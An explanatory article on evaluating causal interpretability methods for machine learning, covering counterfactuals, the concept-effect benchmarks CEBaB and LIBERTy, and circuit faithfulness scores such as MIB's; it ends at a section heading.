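# How to evaluate causal interpretability methods for machine learning: faithfulness, counterfactual validity and human-judged usefulness

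## What causal explanations of a model claim and what there is to check

Causal interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to establish what makes a trained model decide as it does. The model being explained may be a credit scorer, an image classifier or a chatbot. Older explanation methods mostly report which inputs go together with which outputs. A causal explanation is also a claim that the output would have been different if some input, concept or internal component had been different. A rejected applicant or an auditor usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, and records of past decisions alone cannot confirm this.

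### Seeing, doing and imagining

The field takes its vocabulary from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, written P(y | x). For example, a shop can learn from its sales data that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next level, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable to a chosen value, written P(y | do(x)). An example is what will happen if the shop doubles the price. Past sales at high prices are a poor guide, because the market conditions behind those earlier rises may have been quite different.

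Counterfactuals are the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. They are written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. An example is the question "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or above. Observations, however many, do not settle what an intervention would do. Experiments do not settle counterfactuals, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from the patients who received it.

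A structural causal model does settle them. It is a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from its causes and from background factors. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard form, in which every observed variable xᵢ has its own function, xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, uᵢ). The parents are the variable's direct causes, and uᵢ is a background factor with some probability distribution. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

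A small loan case makes this concrete. It resembles one that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use. A lender's model approves an application if

income + 1.1 × savings ≥ 81,

with both amounts in thousands. One applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 10, so the score is 50 + 11 = 61 and the model refuses the loan. Out in the world, savings have causes of their own:

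savings = 0.2 × income + a personal part,

where the personal part covers thrift, inheritance and whatever else is peculiar to the person. For this applicant it is 10 − 0.2 × 50, which is zero.

Savings of 15 thousand on another person's form suggest that the person earns more than 50 thousand. Giving our applicant 5 thousand also raises savings to 15 thousand, but income stays at 50 thousand, because the gift replaces the savings equation and income does not depend on savings.

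Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies to neural networks. Abduction works out the background factors from what happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction uses the equations to calculate the effects. Suppose the applicant had earned 60. Abduction gives a personal part of zero, action sets income to 60, and prediction gives savings of 12. The score would be 73.2, which is still a refusal. Another person who also has an income of 50 but has savings of 13 has a personal part of 3, and would have had savings of 15 with an income of 60. The same intervention gives different answers because a counterfactual is about a particular case.

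A trained network is in one way a much better experimental subject than a patient. Anyone with the weights has every equation and can run the same input twice, changing one thing the second time. But the equations relate enormous numbers of activations (the values the network computes internally), whereas the explanation is about concepts such as refusal, honesty or education.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from the activations at one layer, those activations contain information about refusal, which the model may or may not use. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, but other parts of the model may affect it too, and the effect may not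 hold on new prompts. If a particular edit would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered, that explains only that run, unless a structural model links it to other cases.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Typically, a paper used "encodes" or "the circuit" after an experiment that showed only that an intervention had some effect. Language models did most of the annotating, and a more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47.0%, so the study is better evidence of loose vocabulary than of wrong findings.

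Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about a model's internals remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The difficulty they see is in saying what an edit to the activations changes and what it holds fixed. Anyone can re-run the network, but that does not help with this difficulty.

### Four kinds of explanation and how each could be false

*What's your Use Case?*, a short paper on language models, proposes splitting the aim of a mechanistic account into separate claims along Pearl's levels, each with its own test. Splitting claims this way is useful for causal explanations generally, because the four common kinds fail in different ways.

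A concept effect is the change in a model's output caused by changing one human-level concept in the input, such as a job applicant's education. A claim about a concept effect gives its size, for example that having a master's degree instead of a bachelor's raises the model's score by a given amount. The claim is false if the score changes by a different amount when someone rewrites the application with the other degree and keeps fixed what should stay fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures reference effects with rewritten texts of this sort. The hard part is deciding what should stay fixed. A different degree might have led to a different job history, and whether the rewritten text should include that history depends on a causal model of the applicant.

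Claims about internal mechanisms name parts of the network, often a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that supposedly performs the task. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations in the rest of the network. What would refute a claim about a circuit depends on its exact wording. The claim that the circuit is sufficient is false if the circuit cannot produce the behaviour by itself, and the claim that it is necessary is false if the behaviour continues without it. Calling it "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, so finding a second circuit that performs the task equally well would refute that claim, but not the claim that the first circuit is sufficient.

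A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that an income above $15,000 would have secured the loan. A single query can test this claim, which is false if the model still rejects the changed application. An explanation can also be true but useless if the change is needlessly large, produces a person unlike anyone in the data, or requires something nobody can do. Many different changes can reverse the same decision, which Moraffah and colleagues call the Rashomon effect, so finding another counterfactual doesn't refute the first.

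Language models can also generate reasons for their own answers, but nothing guarantees that these reasons match what produced the answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated an error by the model Gemma-3-27B. Given a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, the model stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The function actually multiplies by the first number and adds the second, so the values run from 2 to 11. A separate AI agent proposed that the parameter names had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. Replacing `max` and `min` with `a` and `b` reduced misstatements from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The same test would apply if Gemma had proposed the reason itself. Passing the test supports a claim about behaviour but does not show how the names act inside the network, and Karvonen and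 colleagues expect many such explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important drivers.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A causal explanation can be about the model or about the world it makes predictions about. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two corresponding notions of a correct explanation: the features responsible for the true label, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. For example, Chou and colleagues mention X-ray classifiers that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the image. Saying that the token raised the score correctly explains the model's prediction, but not the patient's illness.

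Chou and colleagues review the main algorithms for counterfactual explanations and conclude that these rest on no causal theory and deliver spurious correlations instead of causes. This is a fair warning to people who want to act on the explanations, but it is mistaken as a criticism of using them to explain the model. A model that has learned a spurious correlation uses it to make predictions, so the explanation ought to report it.

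In the loan example, the approval rule describes the model and the savings equation describes the world. In the approval rule, a thousand of savings counts as much as 1.1 thousand of income, and a correct explanation of the model has to include that weight even if savings have no bearing on repayment. Predicting the model's decision on a completed form doesn't require the savings equation, but advising the applicant on what to do next does.

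### Faithfulness and persuasiveness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation's account of what drives a model matches what actually drives it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome, because the judge would at least have been wary of an unconvincing explanation.

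Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They would therefore keep human ratings out of faithfulness tests, along with human notes on which words ought to matter. They add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure even that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

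The word "plausibility" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg, like many who work on language, use it to mean persuasiveness. In the literature on counterfactual explanations it usually means realism, or how closely the changed input resembles inputs that occur in the data. Karimi and colleagues gloss "plausible" as "possibly true, believable or realistic", and have in mind constraints such as keeping the changed input in a region where data are dense. An explanation can be realistic without being persuasive, as when an altered loan application looks like many real ones but strikes the applicant as a silly reason for a refusal. Readers of a "plausibility" score need to know whether it came from people's opinions or from a comparison with data.

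### Testing without an answer key

In a 2020 survey of causal interpretability, Moraffah and colleagues asked whether people can interpret an explanation and whether it is causal. For interpretability, they could cite experiments with people, including one in which crowd workers who saw explanations picked the classifier that generalised better 89% of the time. For causality, they had no correct answers to compare explanations with, because the datasets in common use, such as the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, do not contain the true counterfactuals or the true effect of any model component. Xu, Duong and colleagues reported the same gap in *Causality Learning* (2020).

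So the survey relied on proxy scores instead. For counterfactual explanations, these measure how few features change, how close the changed input is to the original and to the training data, how much several explanations differ from one another, and how fast the algorithm runs. Apart from the basic check that the model gives the changed input the promised output, none of these scores bears on causation. Explanations that are quick to compute, change few features and differ from one another can still assume a false relationship between income and savings. Moraffah and colleagues called the evaluation of claims about model components an open problem.

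Proxies have since multiplied, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counts more than 400 evaluation metrics. Test cases with known answers are a more useful development. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generate artificial images, tables and time series from which they can cleanly remove one component at a time, and they take the resulting change in the model's output as that component's true importance. They compared nine explanation methods against this standard, and the results exposed significant limitations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to the metrics themselves. It provides simulated systems with known explanations, on which a sound metric should assign almost no error to a correct explanation and should detect deliberately broken ones. Because these test cases are artificial, a method that recovers the right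 answer in them deserves some trust, but we can only guess how much of that trust carries over to a large language model.

Then there is the matter of who takes part in a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels that researchers still use:

| Level | Who takes part | What the test could look like for the loan model |
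|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Loan officers use explanations to find wrongful refusals |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's decision on an application |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts how many entries an explanation changes |

Tests on the real task are slow and expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want them to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same work. Simplified tasks allow more participants for less money. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (which measures simulatability), or say what would have to change to get a different output. Tests without people are suitable when a method is still immature, when human experiments would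 be unethical, and especially when earlier human studies have shown that the score tracks something people need. Researchers often use scores without that evidence.

The table ranks tests by how close they are to real use, not by how well they measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, so the system would do well on the real task even though every highlight misdescribed the model. Intervening on the model involves no people but gives direct evidence about faithfulness. Only experiments can show whether a good result at one level predicts a good result at another, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this among their open problems.

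## Comparing claimed effects of concepts with measured effects

A tester can score an explanation method's claim about a concept's effect against a reference effect, which is the difference between the explained model's outputs on a text and on a second version with the concept changed. The method has to estimate that difference without seeing the second version. The hard part of the test is producing the right second version, which the two main benchmarks do in different ways.

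### Average and individual effects

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defined the average effect, originally for image classifiers. Let f(X) be the explained model's output on a text X, and let the concept C change from the value c to the value c′. The average causal concept effect is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E stands for the average over the texts that would result. Simply comparing real applications with each degree would give a different number, because people with master's degrees may also be older and more experienced.

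The individual causal concept effect concerns one text x and the background u that produced it, such as who the applicant is and how they write:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

The tester measures the effect for a single text x by computing f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the counterfactual version. If the model gives "recommend" a probability of 0.70 for the original and 0.55 for the altered version, the effect is −0.15. If the model chooses among several answers, the effect is a list of changes in probability, one per answer. The average effect across applicants can be zero even when individual effects are large, because a concept can raise the probability of a recommendation for some applicants and lower it for others.

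### Counterfactual reviews written by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to write the second versions. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked the workers to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) while leaving everything else alone. A concept could be positive, negative or unmentioned. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The resulting dataset had 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor intended.

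The explained models predict a review's star rating. For BERT, an early language model that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned on the reviews, changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the workers' own ratings rose by 1.84. The corresponding increases were 1.42 and 0.98 for service, 1.27 and 0.93 for ambiance, and 0.75 and 0.72 for noise. BERT therefore seems to give service and ambiance more weight than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT must put the effect of service at about 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to what diners think.

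Abraham and colleagues then tested six published explanation methods against a crude baseline, which beat almost all of them. The baseline finds another real review with the concept labels that the counterfactual should have, and uses the model's output on that review instead.

Human edits are a somewhat noisy reference. In 176 cases, the dataset contains two edits of the same review with the same goal, and their majority ratings usually differ by at most one star. This noise matters little for an average over hundreds of pairs. But one star is about the average effect of service, so the reference effect for a single review could be quite inaccurate.

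### Counterfactual texts generated from equations

Crowd workers have to imagine what else, if anything, would be different. *LIBERTy*, the 2026 benchmark, replaces their imagination with a structural causal model. One of its three datasets, CV Screening, has eight concepts describing a job applicant, plus a label for the applicant's quality. The equation for education is

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

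rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, age has three bands, and race has four codes from 0 to 3.

A program draws race, age and gender at random, computes the other concepts in causal order, and records all the noise terms. It also draws a persona (the applicant's reason for choosing the career, a professional skill and a family anecdote) and a template, which is an outline that the language model Gemini-1.5-Pro abstracted from a real personal statement. GPT-4o then writes the applicant's statement from the concept values, persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word, and the same input should give the same text. The personas and templates add variety, because at this setting GPT-4o would write much the same statement for everybody from the concept values alone.

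The counterfactual is computed by abduction, action and prediction. Take a Hispanic woman in the middle age band (race 1, age 1, gender 0) whose education noise is 0.35. Her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Abduction is trivial because the program recorded the noise. Action sets gender to 1. Prediction recomputes education as 0.4 × 3 + 0.35 = 1.55, which rounds to 2, so the counterfactual man has a master's degree.

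The rise in education from 1 to 2 can also change whether the applicant has a certificate, which is determined by rounding 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise. If experience stays at 1 and the noise is 0.1, the result rises from 0.40 to 0.55, which rounds up to 1, so the applicant gains a certificate. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values, using the same persona and template, and the model being explained reads both the original and new statements.

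The second dataset, Workplace Violence Prediction, consists of interviews between nurses and a human resources department. The model uses them to predict no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. In the third, Disease Detection, patients describe their symptoms in forum posts and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Here the label causes the concepts, because the disease produces the symptoms. Together the datasets contain 3,247 pairs of texts, which average more than 300 words each.

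*LIBERTy* evaluates explanations of five models. DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 are small models fine-tuned on the generated texts, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only receive instructions. All five are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Two scores that can disagree

The first score, error distance, measures how far the claimed effect is from the reference effect. *LIBERTy* averages three distances that Abraham and colleagues had reported separately. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists of changes, and ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The norm difference compares only their sizes. The L2 distance, or straight-line distance, reflects both direction and size.

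The second score measures order-faithfulness, a criterion from *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023). An explanation should rank one concept change above another exactly when the first has the greater true effect. For each pair of changes, *LIBERTy* checks whether the claimed effects are in the same order as the reference effects. The score is the share of pairs that match, so a perfect method scores 1 and random ordering would score about 0.5.

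For example, suppose a hiring model can only recommend or reject. Removing an applicant's volunteering changes the probability of "recommend" by −0.15, and replacing a master's with a high-school diploma changes it by −0.40. An explanation's claimed effects are −0.05 and −0.10, which understate the measured effects by two-thirds and three-quarters. Order-faithfulness is still 1 because the effects are in the right order: −0.15 − (−0.40) and −0.05 − (−0.10) are both positive.

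The error distance also includes the probability of "reject", which changes by the opposite amounts. The cosine distances are zero because the explanation has the directions right. The other two distances are each 0.14 for volunteering and 0.42 for education. Averaging the three distances gives 0.09 for volunteering and 0.28 for education, for an overall average of 0.19.

Another explanation might claim effects of −0.30 and −0.25. Its error distance is lower, at 0.14, but it gets the order wrong and scores 0 on order-faithfulness. Which explanation is better depends on whether the reader needs the order, to decide which concept to investigate first, or the size, to decide whether an effect is big enough to matter.

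Error distance also penalizes a wrong direction much more than a wrong size. If the first explanation had claimed +0.05 for volunteering instead of −0.05, its error on that change would have risen from 0.09 to 0.81. An average error is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a few reversed effects can produce the same average as many understated ones.

### Which methods come closest

*LIBERTy* tests eight methods of four kinds. In generation, Gemini-1.5-Pro rewrites the text with the new concept value, and the estimate is the resulting change in the explained model's output. Matching uses existing texts that have the new value and otherwise resemble the original, and averages over the three best matches. Its five versions measure resemblance differently. Some use an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and others compare predicted concept values.

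Erasure removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the explained model's activations, and takes the resulting change in the output as the concept's effect. Attribution, the fourth kind, also finds a direction in the activations for each concept, but then divides the credit for the model's predictive performance among the concepts. It produces only an overall ranking of the concepts.

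| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness on single texts | Order-faithfulness of overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching, similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
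| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generation by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept attribution | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder is clearly the most accurate method on average, although its error of 0.34 is still large. On single texts, generation and erasure rank the effects no better than chance.

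The averages for erasure cover only Disease Detection and the three fine-tuned models, because the method requires access to a model's activations and only makes sense for concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom but not gender. They therefore shouldn't be compared directly with averages over a wider set of cases. On the same cases as erasure, generation has an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, only slightly better than erasure, while fine-tuned matching has an error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79.

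The winner's lead also depends on the model being explained. Fine-tuned matching scores 0.16 and 0.88 when explaining DeBERTa, but 0.48 and 0.70 when explaining GPT-4o. The matching encoder is also a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same label, so it has probably learned to ignore much of what the explained DeBERTa ignores. For GPT-4o on CV Screening, generation has the lowest error (0.43), although fine-tuned matching still orders the effects slightly better. The overall winner may therefore not be the best choice for explaining a large commercial model.

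### Why rewriting wins on one benchmark and loses on the other

On CEBaB, by contrast, rewriting the reviews with ChatGPT was more accurate than matching. Gat and colleagues found average errors of 0.30 to 0.32 for the rewrites and 0.52 for the best matching method. Choosing matches with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating did no better than choosing them at random (0.66 for both), although the same idea came first on *LIBERTy*.

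*LIBERTy* attributes the reversal to how the references were made. The crowd workers made small edits to short reviews, and a language model asked to change one concept makes similar edits. On *LIBERTy*, the equations first carry the change through to other concepts, and Gemini edits the text without access to those equations. It may turn "woman" into "man" and leave the degree alone, when the reference has a man with a master's. Matching picks its candidates from texts produced by the same equations, so the men among them already tend to have the education that the equations give them.

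A second experiment by Gat and colleagues supports part of this account. They built a dataset of tweets in which GPT-4 wrote the reference edits. Rewriting by ChatGPT again had a lower error than the best matching method, 0.39 against 0.59, so its advantage doesn't depend on people writing the reference edits. The advantage seems to come from using edits as references, but tweets are also short and easy to rewrite, and neither experiment separates the two explanations.

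Telling the rewriting model about the causal structure helped little. *LIBERTy* tried four prompts on CV Screening, and their errors ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. Its main comparison uses the prompt that names both the concepts to hold fixed and those that may change. The paper describes this prompt as the best, but it ranks third of the four by reported error. A prompt with lower error would have improved generation's score slightly without changing its rank.

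Gat and colleagues proved that a method that uses only observed data can fail because of a hidden common cause. They also proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always order average effects correctly if the rewrites have, on average, the same effect on the model as a real intervention. Generation's score of 0.61 for overall rankings suggests that rewrites by a language model often don't meet this condition.

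*LIBERTy* argues that testing against human edits measures how well a model imitates human editing, not causal effects. This claim is too strong, because running the explained model on an original and an edited review intervenes on its input, and the difference between its two outputs is a real effect of the edit. The two benchmarks measure the effects of different changes.

### What should stay fixed

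When measuring the effect of changing a concept, confounders should stay fixed. A confounder influences both the changed concept and something else that matters to the outcome. A mediator is a consequence of the changed concept that passes the effect on. In a medical example from Gat and colleagues, a bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. Letting the sore throat change along with the cough gives the cough's total effect on the predicted disease, and holding the sore throat fixed gives the direct effect.

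CEBaB's editors hold everything else fixed when they change a concept, while *LIBERTy* lets mediators change too. The right choice depends on the question. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model discriminates against women needs the direct effect, which is how the model's output changes when the same CV carries a man's name. The total effect in CV Screening also includes gender's influence through education, such as the effect of an extra degree. A researcher studying how unequal access to education affects automated hiring would want the total effect.

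The difference affects one of the main findings of *LIBERTy*, that some large language models are largely insensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in the output probabilities. On CV Screening, GPT-4o scores 0.21 for gender, against 0.43 for DeBERTa. But gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences, so GPT-4o could score 0.21 by responding to degrees and ignoring gender. On Workplace Violence Prediction, GPT-4o scores 0.72 for race, higher than any of the fine-tuned models and higher than the true effect in the equations (0.48). Race influences a nurse's department in this dataset, and GPT-4o responds strongly to department (1.20), so the high score for race isn't good evidence of racial bias. Measuring direct effects as well would show whether GPT-4o responds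 to gender and race themselves.

Another limitation of changing one concept at a time, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is that it cannot test whether an explanation captures interactions between concepts. For example, a model might recommend only applicants with both a master's degree and a certificate. For an applicant who has neither, adding just one would not change the recommendation, so an explanation that called both concepts irrelevant would get a perfect score.

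### Invented equations and artificial prose

*LIBERTy* bases its graphs loosely on a study of Minnesota nurses, medical literature and American labour statistics, but does not claim that they describe the world. One unrealistic equation, for example, sets education to 0.4 times the sum of race, age and gender codes. *LIBERTy* argues that faithfulness concerns the explained model, whose measured responses to the two texts are real however the texts were produced.

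This defence works for each pair of texts, but the equations still determine which texts make up a pair. Race has four codes and gender has two, so changing race can shift education by up to 1.2 before rounding, while changing gender shifts it by only 0.4. This probably helps explain why all five models appear more sensitive to race than to gender on CV Screening. Different equations would give different reference effects for the same models and might also change the ranking of methods. Three invented graphs are also a small sample to generalise from.

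In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) distinguish a graph of how concepts produce a text from a graph of how a model gets from the text to its answer. They try to recover the second kind from the model's own behaviour, partly with *LIBERTy*'s disease texts. The explained model names the relevant concepts and writes chains of altered texts, and an algorithm then infers which concepts influence which. This avoids assuming a graph in advance, but there is no known correct graph to compare the result with, so they check whether the graph is stable and whether a concept's supposed causes predict it well. The graph is itself an explanation that needs testing, so it can't replace the reference effects.

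Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts GPT-4o wrote and found that they expressed 97.9% of the intended concept values in the nurse interviews and all of them in the disease posts, but only 84.7% in CV Screening. If a text doesn't express the intended value, the reference effect isn't the effect of that concept. GPT-4o also tends to state the values it does include outright. One sample applicant mentions her race, her age and her "low socioeconomic background", which few real applicants do. This probably helps matching by predicted concepts, because a classifier can easily detect such statements. The method may do worse on text that only implies the concepts.

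Setting the temperature to zero is also artificial, but with random sampling, two texts could differ by chance as well as because of the intervention. One alternative is to record the random choices and replay them when generating the counterfactual. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues against this because it represents a random process as a deterministic one, and proposes treating the language model as nondeterministic instead. A benchmark built that way could average over many counterfactual texts, but it would need more computation and give a less exact reference for each case.

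### Separating the concept from its wording

Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o can change parts of the text that were meant to stay the same. In a sample pair from CV Screening, the only intended change is from low to medium socioeconomic status, but the second statement also adds that the applicant has led teams and increased client engagement. Strictly, these additions are effects of the intervention, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. But they would make a hiring model that rewards leadership appear to reward higher socioeconomic status.

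Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem can be in *Compared to What?*. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, it did so in 14.1% of cases. The difference is not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is almost no evidence that gender affected the answers. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use a statistical argument to show similarly that simple estimates of a text's effects are substantially biased, because the text mixes the feature of interest with other information.

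Yang and colleagues propose comparing each concept edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they applied this to an earlier study of how medical models respond to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The comparison still detected gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies. It works better with changes in probability than with counts of changed answers, because counts miss real effects that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

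The reference effects in CEBaB and *LIBERTy* are plain differences with no such baseline, but adding one would take little work. For each original text, the tester could generate a few versions with the same concept values but different wording, and measure how much the explained model's output varies. An explanation should not lose points for missing a reference effect smaller than this variation. *RATE* (2024) estimates how attributes of a text affect the scores of reward models, which grade other models' answers. It uses a related check, in which a language model changes an attribute and then changes it back. A perfect rewriter would return the original text, so any difference in score between the original and the second rewrite must come from the rewriting.

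## Testing circuits by replacing the rest of the network

The reference effects in CEBaB and LIBERTy come from changing a model's input text. To test a claim about a circuit, researchers instead change signals inside the network. They leave the circuit intact, replace the signals it receives from the rest of the network, and measure how much of the model's original behaviour remains.

### What to put in place of the missing signals

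The standard example is a name-completion task called indirect object identification. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) attributed this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The other main components, MLP blocks, transform the information at each word separately. A circuit can be a list of components or a list of the connections between them (edges). A list of edges is more precise because it also specifies which signals each component receives.

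Of the three main ways researchers replace the excluded signals, the crudest is to set them to zero. A signal that is never zero in normal use may then disrupt the components that receive it, even if it has nothing to do with names. Another way is to use each signal's average over many prompts, which keeps it near its usual level but removes whatever is specific to the sentence being tested.

The third method is to copy activations from a second input, called the donor, which the network processes separately. For the sentence about Mary and John, the donor could be the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The excluded components then supply evidence for "John", and the circuit has to produce "Mary" despite it. Researchers call the three methods zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. "Activation patching" can mean either resampling alone or all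 three.

The choice of donor also determines what the circuit is supposed to explain. The two sentences about Mary and John are almost identical, and both call for a name next, so the donor's activations still contain that information. The test therefore covers only the choice between the names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. Sheng and Fu (2026) add in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that a donor with the two names swapped and a donor with the sentence reworded can make different heads appear necessary. We cannot tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the mechanism differs or the donors just leave different information unchanged.

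### The faithfulness ratio

To turn the surviving behaviour into a score, let m be the network's preference for the right name. It is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. (A logit is the raw number that a model gives a word before converting it into a probability.) The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

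where "full" is the intact network and "empty" is the network with every component replaced.

Suppose m is 4 for the intact network, −1 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit. Then f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the preference that replacing everything removes.

The ratio can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit with m = 5 has a faithfulness of 1.2, which can happen when the excluded components normally suppress the right answer. A circuit with m = −2 has a faithfulness of −0.2, which means it performs worse than keeping no components at all.

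Averaging can also hide failures. If the intact network has m = 4 on every sentence, and a circuit has m = 8 on half of them and −2 on the other half, the circuit's average is 3 and its faithfulness is again 0.8. But the circuit picks the wrong name half the time. Comparing its answers with the network's on each sentence would reveal this.

### Two scores for a discovery method

A circuit that contains the whole network has a faithfulness of 1 automatically, so faithfulness means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods of finding circuits over a range of sizes. A method gives each edge an importance score, and the benchmark builds circuits that contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on up to 100% of the edges. With k for the share of edges and Cₖ for the circuit of that size, MIB computes two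 areas:

performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk,

model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.7 over the other half, its performance ratio is 1.0, the same as for a method that matches the network at every size. Its model distance is 0.3, because overshooting and undershooting both count as errors.

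Researchers need the performance ratio to find which components help a model do a task well. If they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, they need the model distance, because a component that pushes towards the wrong answer is part of that explanation.

For a given set of circuits, the performance ratio cannot differ from 1 by more than the model distance. The best general method in MIB has a performance ratio of 3.20 and a model distance of 0.04 for name completion in Gemma-2, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Probably the circuits with the high performance ratio contain edges that favour the right name, while those with the low model distance contain edges with strong effects in either direction. Anyone who claims that a method "finds faithful circuits" needs to specify which kind.

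### What MIB found

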